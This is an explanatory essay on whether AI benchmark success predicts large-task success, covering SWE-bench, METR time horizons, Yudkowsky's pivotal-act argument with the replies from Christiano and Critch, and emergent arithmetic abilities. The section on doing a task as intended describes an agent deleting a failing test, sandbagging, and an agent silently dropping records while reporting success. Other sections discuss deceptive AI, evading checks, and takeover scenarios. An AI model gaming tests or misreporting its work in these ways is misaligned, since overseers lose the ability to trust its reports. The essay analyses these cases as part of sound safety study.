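# Does an AI's success on small tasks predict success on large, world-changing ones?

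## The question and the terms it needs

AI developers, governments and researchers often have to judge what an AI system could do by testing it on tasks much smaller than the ones that matter most to them. For example, SWE-bench Verified tests software repair on 500 real faults that users reported in open-source Python programs, with automatic checks of whether each proposed repair works. Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, repaired 97% of the faults, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a results page that the testing company Vals AI last updated on 1 September 2026. An attempt took a little under ten minutes and cost about $1.29.

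The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has a much larger software job. Its Individual Master File, a system more than sixty years old, holds the official account records of individual taxpayers, and nearly all the agency's other systems depend on its output. The US Government Accountability Office reports in *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) that the agency began replacing the file in 2009, had spent $2 billion on the work by September 2024 and at that time planned to finish in fiscal year 2028. In March 2025 the agency paused its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities. The journalist Jacob Bogage reported in *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season* (2026) that the agency had dropped a plan to overhaul much of its old mainframe and would link its separate data systems instead.

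A 97% success rate on the repairs removes one reason to expect an AI to fail at replacing the master file, since a system that could not repair a clearly described fault could not rewrite the file either. Many other reasons remain. Each repair starts from a written description of the fault and ends with checks that quickly show whether it worked. Replacing the master file means working out what decades of old code do, getting many offices to agree on what the new system should do, and moving taxpayers' records while the agency goes on collecting tax. When the IRS explained why it had spent less than planned on modernisation in fiscal year 2024, it cited delayed contracts, unfilled posts and changed requirements, none of which are part of the repair tests.

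Most of the repairs are short, even for software work. A human programmer would need less than an hour for 455 of the 500 and more than four hours for only three. Claude Opus 5 completed all three of the longest, but three tasks are too few to show a trend. The research group Epoch AI judged that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium faults in Python programs on their own, which is a far narrower claim than one about multi-year projects. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has stopped reporting its scores on this test because, it says, gains increasingly reflect how much of the test was in a model's training data.

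People draw the same kind of inference where more is at stake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies and governments base decisions about releasing new models partly on such tests. The report calls the difference between test results and what happens in real use the "evaluation gap". In the debate over catastrophic risk, some writers argue that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not carry out a "pivotal act", a single large action that would prevent others from building an AI that destroys the world. Whether success on small tasks helps predict success on large ones is central to that argument too.

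### Models, agents and tests

Claude Opus 5 is a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a written request, into an output, such as text or computer code. A model by itself cannot open a file or run a command. To repair a program, it needs software around it that gives it the bug report, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and lets it continue. Engineers call this software a scaffold, or sometimes a harness. A model that works this way, using tools over many steps without a person guiding each one, is called an agent.

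Vals AI chose a bare scaffold, which gives every model only a command line, so that differences in score would come mainly from the models. The choice of scaffold can noticeably change a score. On the same 500 faults, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repaired 82.6% with the bare scaffold and 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, although headlines usually mention only the model.

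SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which people use to compare models and follow progress over time. A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models all score close to full marks, so it no longer separates a good model from a better one. Vals AI has retired SWE-bench Verified for this reason. Saturation means only that this set of tasks has become too easy to measure further progress, not that AI has mastered the whole field.

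A low score is also ambiguous, because too little elicitation can make a model look weaker than it is. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, by improving the instructions, adding tools, allowing more computing time or giving the model some extra training. It can also make a model look stronger than it is, if testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks that they later report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, testers tune on 70 to 80% of the tasks and keep the rest unseen for the final result.

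The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that prompting methods and tools often improve quickly after a model's release, so an ability that even careful elicitation could not bring out at launch may appear some months later. It recommends leaving a margin for such improvements or treating a test result as valid only for a limited time.

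### Being able to do a task and doing it as intended

Suppose a programmer gives an agent a faulty program and a failing test, and asks it to make the test pass. The agent deletes the line of the test that reports the failure. The test now passes, and an automatic scorer may record a success, but the fault is still there. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this among the shortcuts that evaluators should look for. The deletion shows that the agent did something other than what the programmer wanted, but not whether it could have repaired the fault.

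The question is partly about ability, or whether the AI can do the task. It is also about alignment, an AI's tendency to use whatever abilities it has in the way its developers or users intend. An agent may pursue exactly what its user wants but fail because the job is too hard, or it may have the skill but satisfy only the literal wording of the request. In experiments, researchers have also seen models perform below their real ability, which they call sandbagging. The resulting poor score looks like a lack of skill but comes from the model's conduct.

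A reviewer who reads the changed lines of a small repair will usually catch the deleted check. The same kind of shortcut is much harder to see in a large project. An agent moving the tax agency's records might write a conversion program that silently drops every record it cannot convert, then truthfully report that all the converted records match the originals. To find the problem, somebody would have to know how many records there should be, and in an old and poorly documented system that may be a research question of its own. Because people can check the work on small tasks but often cannot on large ones, an AI's good conduct on small tasks needs a separate argument, which evidence of skill does not supply, before it counts as evidence about large ones.

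### Partial success

Most test results report neither complete success nor complete failure, and "it partly works" can describe quite different situations.

An AI may succeed on only some of the tasks in a set. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 97% by repairing 485 of 500 faults. Each repair is complete in itself, and a user could use it regardless of what happened with the other 499 faults.

An AI, or a group of people, may instead succeed on some steps of one task. The IRS's modernisation, treated as one large task, is an example that does not involve AI. GAO found that the agency delivered 181 of 190 projects (95%) on time in fiscal year 2024, meaning within 15 days of the planned date. But after fifteen years the agency still had not finished replacing its master file, and one key milestone towards that goal had slipped nine years, from 2014 to 2023. Completed steps may well be useful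 in themselves, but their number is a poor guide to how close the whole task is to completion.

The remaining possibility is that an agent succeeds on only some attempts at the same task. On its results page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete with a stated probability, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR ran each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

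An average would hide that pattern. An agent that succeeds half the time might always complete one half of the tasks and never the other, or it might have an even chance on every task. Running the agent again can help if its results vary between attempts and the user can tell a good result from a bad one. On tasks the agent always fails, another run only costs money. Some benchmarks count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, a rule known as pass@k. This measures whether the agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, not how often it succeeds, so the score is higher than an average over single attempts whenever results vary between attempts.

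### Kinds of large task

Length alone does not make a task large in the sense that matters here. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour by doing one each. Debugging a complicated system can be a single long task, because each repair exposes new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. For tasks that are large because of their length, difficulty or stakes, it helps to ask how failure occurs.

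Some large tasks are chains, in which every step must succeed. To replace the master file, for example, somebody must understand the old rules, write the new code, convert the records and connect the other systems, and an error at any stage can spoil what follows. People can often redo a failed step, but only if they notice the failure. Success on a chain therefore depends heavily on reliability and the ability to catch mistakes, and a score for separate small tasks does not clearly measure either.

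Other tasks are searches, in which one success among many attempts is enough. A mathematician looking for a proof can throw away a thousand failed drafts and lose only the effort, as long as they can recognise a correct one. An intruder looking for a way into a computer network is in a similar position, though failed attempts may raise an alarm. An agent that succeeds one time in a hundred could be very useful for a search even if it is hopeless for a chain.

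Some tasks allow only one attempt. A team landing a spacecraft on another planet can rehearse for years on the ground, but a crash ends the mission. In AI safety, the case that worries people most is the first use of an AI able to cause a catastrophe, because failure there would leave no chance to correct the method. Small tasks serve as rehearsals for such a task, and how well they predict success depends on how closely they resemble the large one.

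Real projects mix these kinds of task. A chain may contain a step that is itself a search, such as finding the cause of an obscure fault. Planning can also change a task from one kind to another. If the tax agency keeps its old system running beside the new one for a season, the final switch is no longer a single attempt, because staff can go back and try again. Much of the disagreement about what AI could safely do is about whether the most important tasks allow this kind of arrangement.

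### Three meanings of "threshold"

Discussions of AI progress often focus on a threshold that a model has crossed or will soon cross. "Threshold" can mean at least three things.

As a model's size or the computing power used to train it increases, its score on a test may stay near zero for a long stretch and then climb steeply. Researchers call a capability emergent when it arises unexpectedly during training and is hard to predict even with full knowledge of the training set-up. A steep rise of this kind is a change in the score on one test, and the ability behind it may be harmless.

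"Threshold" can also mean the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous in the world. That level depends on much besides the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottlenecks", the obstacles that currently stop people from doing severe harm. If novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they lack laboratory skills, a model that can guide them through laboratory work removes the obstacle. If they fail because they cannot get the materials, the same model makes much less difference. Better defences can raise the threshold, and new tools can lower it.

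The word can also refer to a line in a rule. Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerably risky without safeguards. A common example is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training create and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If there is evidence that a model has such an ability, the framework calls for action, such as extra safeguards or a further assessment of whether to release it. The choice of where to put the line depends on how much risk the company will accept and how far it trusts its tests. The usual term is "capability threshold", though people also use it for the danger level.

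An ability that improves steadily can become dangerous at a particular point without a jump in any score, just as a river that rises two centimetres an hour still tops its bank at a particular moment. A cautious company may set its line well below the level it fears, but poor elicitation can undo that caution because a model may pass the line before its testers notice. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a modest benchmark gain is weak evidence of danger while a model is far from the level of concern. Near that level, it says, a small gain could reflect meaningful progress towards it, and inferences from benchmark scores to real-world risk become less reliable.

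## The argument that no weak AI task could be pivotal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that no AI task is both small enough to be safe and large enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. If he is right, developers could succeed at harmless tasks for years without getting closer to the one success he thinks matters. He made the argument in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle roughly the full range of problems that people can. Yudkowsky expects it to kill everyone if developers stay on their present course.

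Points 5 to 9 and point 30 of the essay contain three premises and a conclusion:

1. A harmless AI does not stop anybody else from building a dangerous one.
2. Stopping everybody else takes a very large act.
3. People cannot perform an act that large by themselves, and an AI that could perform it would not be passively safe. It would have the ability to do catastrophic harm, whatever its aims.
4. So no AI task is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everybody else.

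Yudkowsky assumes that about two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A careful leader therefore gains little by using its AI only for things that seem safe. Making a sponge is also safe, he remarks, but it does not stop Facebook AI Research, his example of a less careful laboratory, from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the leader has to use its head start to perform a pivotal act.

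He mostly defends the premise about dangerous abilities. He reasons that if people could already stop every rival project, they would not need to wait for AI. They cannot, because the rivals do not want to stop and are about as capable as the people trying to stop them. Anyone who uses an AI to stop them is therefore relying on it to work out something that people could not. In point 8 he adds that the methods that make an AI good at tasks people want done also make it good at tasks they do not want done, much as a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones.

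In point 30, Yudkowsky argues that people could not solve this problem by having the AI write a plan and checking it before anyone carries it out. He reasons that a plan better than any they could devise will draw on facts they do not know, so they cannot work out all its effects.

The argument implies that developers of a strong AI would have to rely on its alignment, because they could no longer rely on its weakness. It does not settle whether the AI would do what they intend. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the conditions that prevent it. He separately claims that developers would have to get alignment right on the first critical try.

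### The example of burning all GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a large enough act is to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. In his version, an AI designs self-replicating, molecule-sized machines that spread through the open air, find the chips and destroy them.

He does not advocate doing this, because the machines would have to work across the whole surface of the Earth, an extremely complicated environment that makes the task harder to align than it needs to be. He uses the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, which he thinks it overstates only slightly. Every act that he considers sufficient also lies outside the "Overton window", the range of proposals that people treat as acceptable in public debate. Using an example that he would not carry out lets him discuss the scale of the problem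 without having to defend a real plan.

Yudkowsky had already discussed this example, then called "melt all GPUs", in a long online conversation in 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who is less sure that alignment will be so hard. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not name it. This makes the argument hard to test, because its conclusion depends on how much power the smallest sufficient act needs, and outsiders can examine only an example that Yudkowsky calls an overestimate.

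### What counts as pivotal

The term "pivotal act" is older than the essay. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, recalls in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that the online encyclopedia Arbital had an entry on it in 2015, and that the term spread quickly after the 2021 conversations were released. Raemon suspects that most people picked up its meaning from context without ever reading the entry.

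Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry calls the term "guarded", meaning that its definition is deliberately narrow, because people seeking money or attention for a project are tempted to argue that it is somehow relevant to the fate of the world. For example, someone might argue that driverless cars could put truck drivers out of work, which could slow growth, make countries more hostile, and make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Under the entry's definition, such a chain of influences does not make work on truckers' unemployment pivotal.

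The listed examples of potential pivotal acts include raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone now alive, and preventing the creation of any hostile superintelligence, even temporarily. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not qualify. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

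One potential pivotal act would not stop anyone from building AI. In this scenario, an AI helps to copy fifty human researchers into software and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives them about 27 years to work on alignment each day. They might still fail, and rival projects would go on, but Arbital counts the event as pivotal because it would improve their chances so much. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay sets a stricter test, which requires the act to prevent others from building an AI that destroys the world. An act could meet the older definition and fail this test, so it matters which one someone means by saying that no weak pivotal act exists. Copying researchers into software is hardly a weak task, but other acts that improve the odds without stopping anyone might be.

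### A proof, or a search that found nothing

In point 7 Yudkowsky writes that nobody has named a weak pivotal act because "nothing like that exists", and that there is no reason it should. He argues that either people can perform the act without AI, in which case they should do it, or they cannot, in which case the AI must be better than them at something.

Exceeding people at something is not always dangerous, however. Chess programs have been better than any human player for years without being dangerous. Ngo pointed out that AI systems outperformed humans at quite a few tasks without being general enough to even try to take over the world, and Yudkowsky agreed. The dilemma also leaves out work that people know how to do but cannot do in sufficient quantity. For example, checking every program that runs a country's power grid may require no new discovery, only far more skilled labor than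 the country has. Many copies of an AI with ordinary skills could supply that labor. It would take a further argument to show that the copies must be dangerous, or that nothing they could do would be pivotal.

Yudkowsky was most open to the possibility of safe superhuman ability when he and Ngo discussed mathematics. He imagined aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. In that world, he said, a plausible plan would be to build an AI that finds the proof by combining a vast number of memorised patterns, without thinking about mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure it would work, but nothing he believed about intelligence ruled it out. If anyone found a pivotal act that consisted only of proving theorems, he would want everybody to work on it.

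The objection in point 30 also doesn't apply to machine-checked proofs, because a simple program can verify a proof that no person could have found. Arbital describes a more tightly confined AI that can only output proofs of statements people chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the statement is provable. Nobody knows of a statement whose provability would save the world, but according to the entry, MIRI would make this kind of AI a high research priority if someone thought of one.

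Yudkowsky says people have looked for a pivotal use of theorem-proving AI and not found one. Their failure is evidence that no such use exists, but it is not proof, and a single good example would show otherwise. The strength of that evidence depends on who looked, for how long and for what sort of act. The searchers were mostly a small group of people thinking about what one AI developer might do alone.

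Beyond mathematics, Yudkowsky relies on his view that difficult abilities have a lot in common. He told Ngo that people who do not understand how intelligence works will overestimate how cleanly abilities can be separated. Ngo answered that ignorance could also produce the opposite error, because people who do not know how different human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens, and said that somebody who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. So people's ignorance about intelligence does not favour either side.

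In a later conversation (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Ngo asked what mental steps an AI would need to invent molecular machines. Yudkowsky listed inventing new concepts, throwing away old generalisations and working out which questions to ask, all in areas where simulating a billion practice examples would be impractical. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could do none of this. Yudkowsky asked why an AI that could would not also notice that the world contains people, and notice itself. Ngo found the point about AlphaFold fairly persuasive, though he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems. The exchange made the link between ability and danger more believable for inventing molecular machines, but it did not show that every pivotal act needs an invention of that kind.

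### Whether many weak tasks could add up

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI could reduce the danger through several contributions, none of which would have to be decisive. It could help with alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For instance, if trustworthy AI systems were already doing the most profitable work and had fixed the easiest security flaws, a hostile newcomer would have fewer quick ways to gain money and computers.

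Arbital illustrates the issue with cards dealt from a deck in which a black ace stands for a superintelligence that ruins the future and a red ace for one that turns out well. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Yet forty cards that each added one percentage point would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, even though none of them was pivotal.

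The entry's answer would be that small contributions usually have little effect among many other inputs, and that developers keep taking risks in the meantime. Forty helpful contributions are useless if a catastrophe comes after the fifth. Weak tasks also help careless developers, since a tool that speeds up safety research will often speed up other AI research too. Christiano's view therefore depends on helpful contributions arriving early enough and outweighing the harmful ones. He thinks this likely, because he expects AI to improve gradually and to be very useful before it is catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps, which would leave less time for contributions to build up.

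Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about the same thing in their later conversation. Ngo argued that AI's effect on the world should grow fairly smoothly, because at every stage people will do whatever the AI cannot. Yudkowsky replied that until AI can do without human help, it will mostly make possible things that combine one new AI ability with many human ones, and that companies will take the profits from those and not attempt anything more ambitious. Ngo's point is more useful for judging a weak AI, because what it can achieve depends on the people working with it, while Yudkowsky's reply is a guess about what those people will choose to do.

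Christiano also expects early AI systems to train on smaller tasks that give quick feedback, then combine those abilities in big collaborative projects, at first with many people involved. If he is right, success on small tasks would be part of how AI achieves large ones. But a project made up of weak tasks is not necessarily weak. If a thousand copies of an AI could design a dangerous technology together, the fact that each copy was safe working alone would be little evidence that the group was safe.

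Christiano also rejects the claim that people could not check an AI's proposals. He says that in practically every field of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing it. This is true of checking that something works as intended, since an engineer can test a new battery without being able to invent one. It is less reassuring about whether the thing does anything else. Yudkowsky's comparison in point 30 is with a person as clever as the checker who is trying to deceive them, and ordinary engineering tests do not assume that the inventor is trying to deceive the tester. Christiano warns that he mostly states his disagreements without argument, so readers are left to weigh a strong rule of thumb against the hard case of a deceptive AI.

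### Whether one actor must act alone

Several of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would require an AI developer to have overwhelming power over everyone else and to use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano objects that the same power would let the developer dictate how the whole world is run, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to achieve such restrictions, even though success would be unusual by historical standards. He also thinks Yudkowsky would need to know far more about how governments work to justify his confidence that this approach will fail.

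Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, considers a company that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, for example by hacking into their computers or destroying their hardware. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he argues that the plan would do harm even if the company never carried it out. The company would need staff willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents, and they might soon distrust one another too. Other companies would hear of the plan when employees changed jobs. Fearing for their property and physical safety, they would race harder and take more risks.

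Critch agrees that humanity should be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, for instance with devices that disable electronics without explosives, but he thinks AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them. He also sees a gap in the reasoning behind such plans, because the need for somebody to stop unsafe projects does not mean that the first company to build safe AGI must do it with its own AI. Long before it builds safe AGI, the company could show surprising new AI abilities to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation.

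In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a follow-up from the same year, Critch quotes Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists and says he believes it is correct. Unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes that if no single actor could safely change the world that much, many states and companies should each make part of the change. He calls the result a pivotal outcome and the shared work that leads to it a pivotal process. The change could come piece by piece, and nobody would need to fear that one company was about to impose it.

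This removes the assumption, implied by the phrase "pivotal act", that one actor must do everything. Critch claims only that the shared route is safer and more practical, not that it will succeed. He lists the drawbacks of planning to act alone but doesn't estimate how likely either plan is to work. Someone who thinks cooperation between governments is almost hopeless could accept every drawback he lists and still prefer to act alone.

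### Three proposals and the objections to them

Ngo suggested that an AI might persuade governments to slow AI development by producing arguments, demonstrations or proofs that frighten the world's main decision-makers. Yudkowsky answered that arguments that compelling would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst ability to try to align. He thinks the proposal fails because the AI would not be passively safe.

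Critch's version needs no special power of persuasion, since the company would show outsiders what its systems can do. This looks weak enough to be safe, but it might not be pivotal. Commenters on his post pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Its dangers are easy to understand, and governments had seen alarming demonstrations, yet the world had not banned it.

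Treaties give evidence on both sides. In the later conversation, Yudkowsky mentioned the failed treaties on biological weapons. The researcher Carl Shulman explained that they had no means of verification because the great powers did not care much about those weapons. The agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons did include verification, and it worked. Ngo added that a true account of the next eighty years of nuclear weapons would have seemed wildly optimistic to someone in the 1930s, and Yudkowsky conceded that those years had gone surprisingly well compared with earlier history. Ngo expects AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful, but he thinks governments may be able to monitor details such as its need for large amounts of computing power. Limits on AI might therefore work if governments cared enough to verify them, and a good demonstration could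 help make them care.

Another proposal is monitoring. Ngo imagined AI watching every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. Yudkowsky replied that monitoring strict enough to work would be politically impossible, and that any monitoring that countries accepted would fail once the knowledge of how to build AGI had spread. He also asked why people weren't already doing this if it was possible, since the AI seemed to contribute so little. His objection here is that the act is too small, rather than that the AI would be unsafe. But the AI may contribute more than he assumes. Inspectors need to process large amounts of data without revealing each side's secrets, and if AI made that cheaper and more trustworthy, countries might accept a treaty they would reject today.

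The last proposal is to help defenders secure computer systems. Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices around the world can disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. In a reply to the post, Yudkowsky asked what "more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software so that nobody could break into it. He also asked who would control the devices, how they would watch every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he uses the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such a plan is, whereas a vague plan only sounds less frightening.

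Other readers disagreed about whether security on that scale needs superhuman AI. One said that engineers can already build systems that are extremely hard to attack, by making their code unchangeable, limiting their connections and having several separate computers check one another. Another replied that a system looking for rogue AI cannot be so simple, because it has to take in large amounts of information and accept updates. So the full proposal may well need abilities that are not passively safe. A modest version, in which AI finds and repairs flaws in ordinary software, might be safe and would make some attacks harder, but it would not prevent a rival from training a dangerous AI on its own computers.

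How capable an AI must be to be pivotal also depends on politics. A commenter on Critch's earlier post suggested that a group with less technical ability needs more political ability, and vice versa. If a few governments control most of the advanced chips and already trust one another's inspectors, a fairly weak AI might be enough, but if twenty companies can build dangerous AI in secret, even a very strong one might not be. Nobody can say in advance how capable the AI must be, because that depends on how many rivals there are and how willing they are to cooperate.

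### Later positions

In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, prefers to speak of an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI because the phrase leaves open what form the defence takes. She still agrees with an important part of Yudkowsky's argument, that the defence needs an aligned AI capable enough to run it.

People have kept looking for a better candidate. One post from around 2024, collected under LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts*, asks whether bacteria that decompose metal would count as a weak pivotal act. In a 2025 post, otto.barten urged readers to reconsider the pivotal act and offered a version described in the title as better.

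Yudkowsky has put more weight on politics. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, calls for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. This is consistent with his argument about weak tasks, because people would carry out the pivotal act themselves. In 2021, though, he told Ngo that monitoring strict enough to work was politically infeasible, and the agreement he now recommends would need monitoring at least as strict.

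## Arithmetic and abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a disagreement similar to Christiano and Yudkowsky's over whether progress is gradual or comes in sharp jumps. The best-known example is addition. Current models add large numbers easily, but a few years ago the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger models, with little sign of it in smaller ones.

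Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. As models grow and train on more text, their average prediction error, or "loss", falls along a smooth curve that researchers can extend over several orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks improve less smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered dozens of tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, then did much better. They argued that nobody could predict these emergent abilities by extending the trend from smaller models.

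Their arithmetic example came from BIG-Bench, a collaborative collection of more than 200 tests. The task was to add and subtract three-digit numbers and multiply two-digit ones, with two worked examples in each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, when its score rose steeply. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters and about five times as much training computation. GPT-3 began to solve sums with four- or five-digit numbers only at 175 billion parameters.

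People can also misjudge why a model fails at a given size. GPT-3 could not do Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.

The size at which a model gains an ability depends partly on how developers train and prompt the model, so anyone predicting that size is also guessing at those choices. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters while larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 stayed near chance, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Teaching LaMDA to write out its intermediate steps improved its eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters and above.

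### The chance of getting every digit right

The tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) gives the example of 100 plus 278, where 376 is much closer than −9.34 but both answers score zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this kind of scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

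Suppose an answer has n digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, regardless of how it does on the others. It gets the first digit right with probability p, the first two with probability p × p, and so on. The probability that the whole answer is right is therefore p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. For a five-digit answer this gives:

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of digits right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
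|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 59% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 95% |

The middle column rises in proportion to p. The last column stays near zero until the model gets half the digits right, then climbs quickly. The climb is later and steeper for longer answers. A model needs a p of about 0.79 to get half of all three-digit answers completely right, and about 0.87 for five-digit answers. This fits the fact that GPT-3 managed the longer sums only at a larger size.

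Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's loss on each token (the chunk of text it produces in one step, here roughly a digit) falls smoothly as its number of parameters grows. Since p equals e to the power of minus the loss, the chance of getting all n tokens right is e to the power of minus n times the loss. An answer five times as long therefore needs one-fifth the loss for the same chance of being perfect.

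The formula assumes that errors are independent, which the three researchers acknowledge is untrue. Digits in a sum affect one another through carrying, and the stages of a long project also affect one another. If a model got every digit right in half its sums and every digit wrong in the rest, its p would be 0.5. The formula would give a score of 3%, but the model would actually score 50%. Predicting how often a model gets the whole right therefore requires knowing both how often it gets the parts right and whether its mistakes tend to occur together.

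### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or change to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size, so the scoring must have produced the jump.

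They also tested the models on more questions. By the formula, a model that gets each digit right 20% of the time will get all of a five-digit answer right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will almost always score zero on a test with 100 questions. With enough questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

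Their evidence beyond arithmetic is more mixed. Two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had listed in BIG-Bench, but that figure proves little by itself, because those measures are two of the most common ways to score a language model. A better test used multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's scores had seemed to jump. The jumps disappeared when the researchers scored LaMDA by the probability it gave to the correct option.

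Schaeffer and colleagues could also create jumps on purpose. Small networks that recognise handwritten digits became steadily more accurate as they grew. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified every digit in a group correctly, the same kind of network seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. The researchers say that some of the emergent abilities reported in language models come from the way they were measured, but not that language models never have such abilities.

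### What a smooth measure leaves open

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), replied that people who ask a chatbot for 15 + 23 want 38, and that 37 is little use to them. He is right about usefulness, since users need to know when the whole answer will be reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues are also right about progress, because a forecaster needs the smooth measure to see that a model is improving.

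The smooth measure would serve both purposes if it could predict the all-or-nothing score. In 2022, Wei's team found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss kept improving while the scores stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. It also isn't obvious in advance which measure will be smooth. Wei's team tried BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer's wording with a reference text and seem to give partial credit, but the jumps remained. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this is because both scores can fall sharply after a small increase in the error rate. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable in the sense that the work does not explain how to predict which measures will show an abrupt improvement.

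In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares the problem to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jumping height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Someone who measures height can anticipate success. For many real tasks, Barak points out, people may not know how to break the task into simpler parts until they have solved it. Arithmetic is unusually easy to break down because its parts are digits, which everyone can see and count. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a new scientific discovery, or for most of the large tasks that people worry about.

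Partial credit does not remove every jump either. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, measuring the probability of the correct answer as well as accuracy. Both measures improved abruptly once the loss fell below a certain level. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), claims of emergence also usually rest on the assumption that models have not simply memorised the answers, which nobody has conclusively verified.

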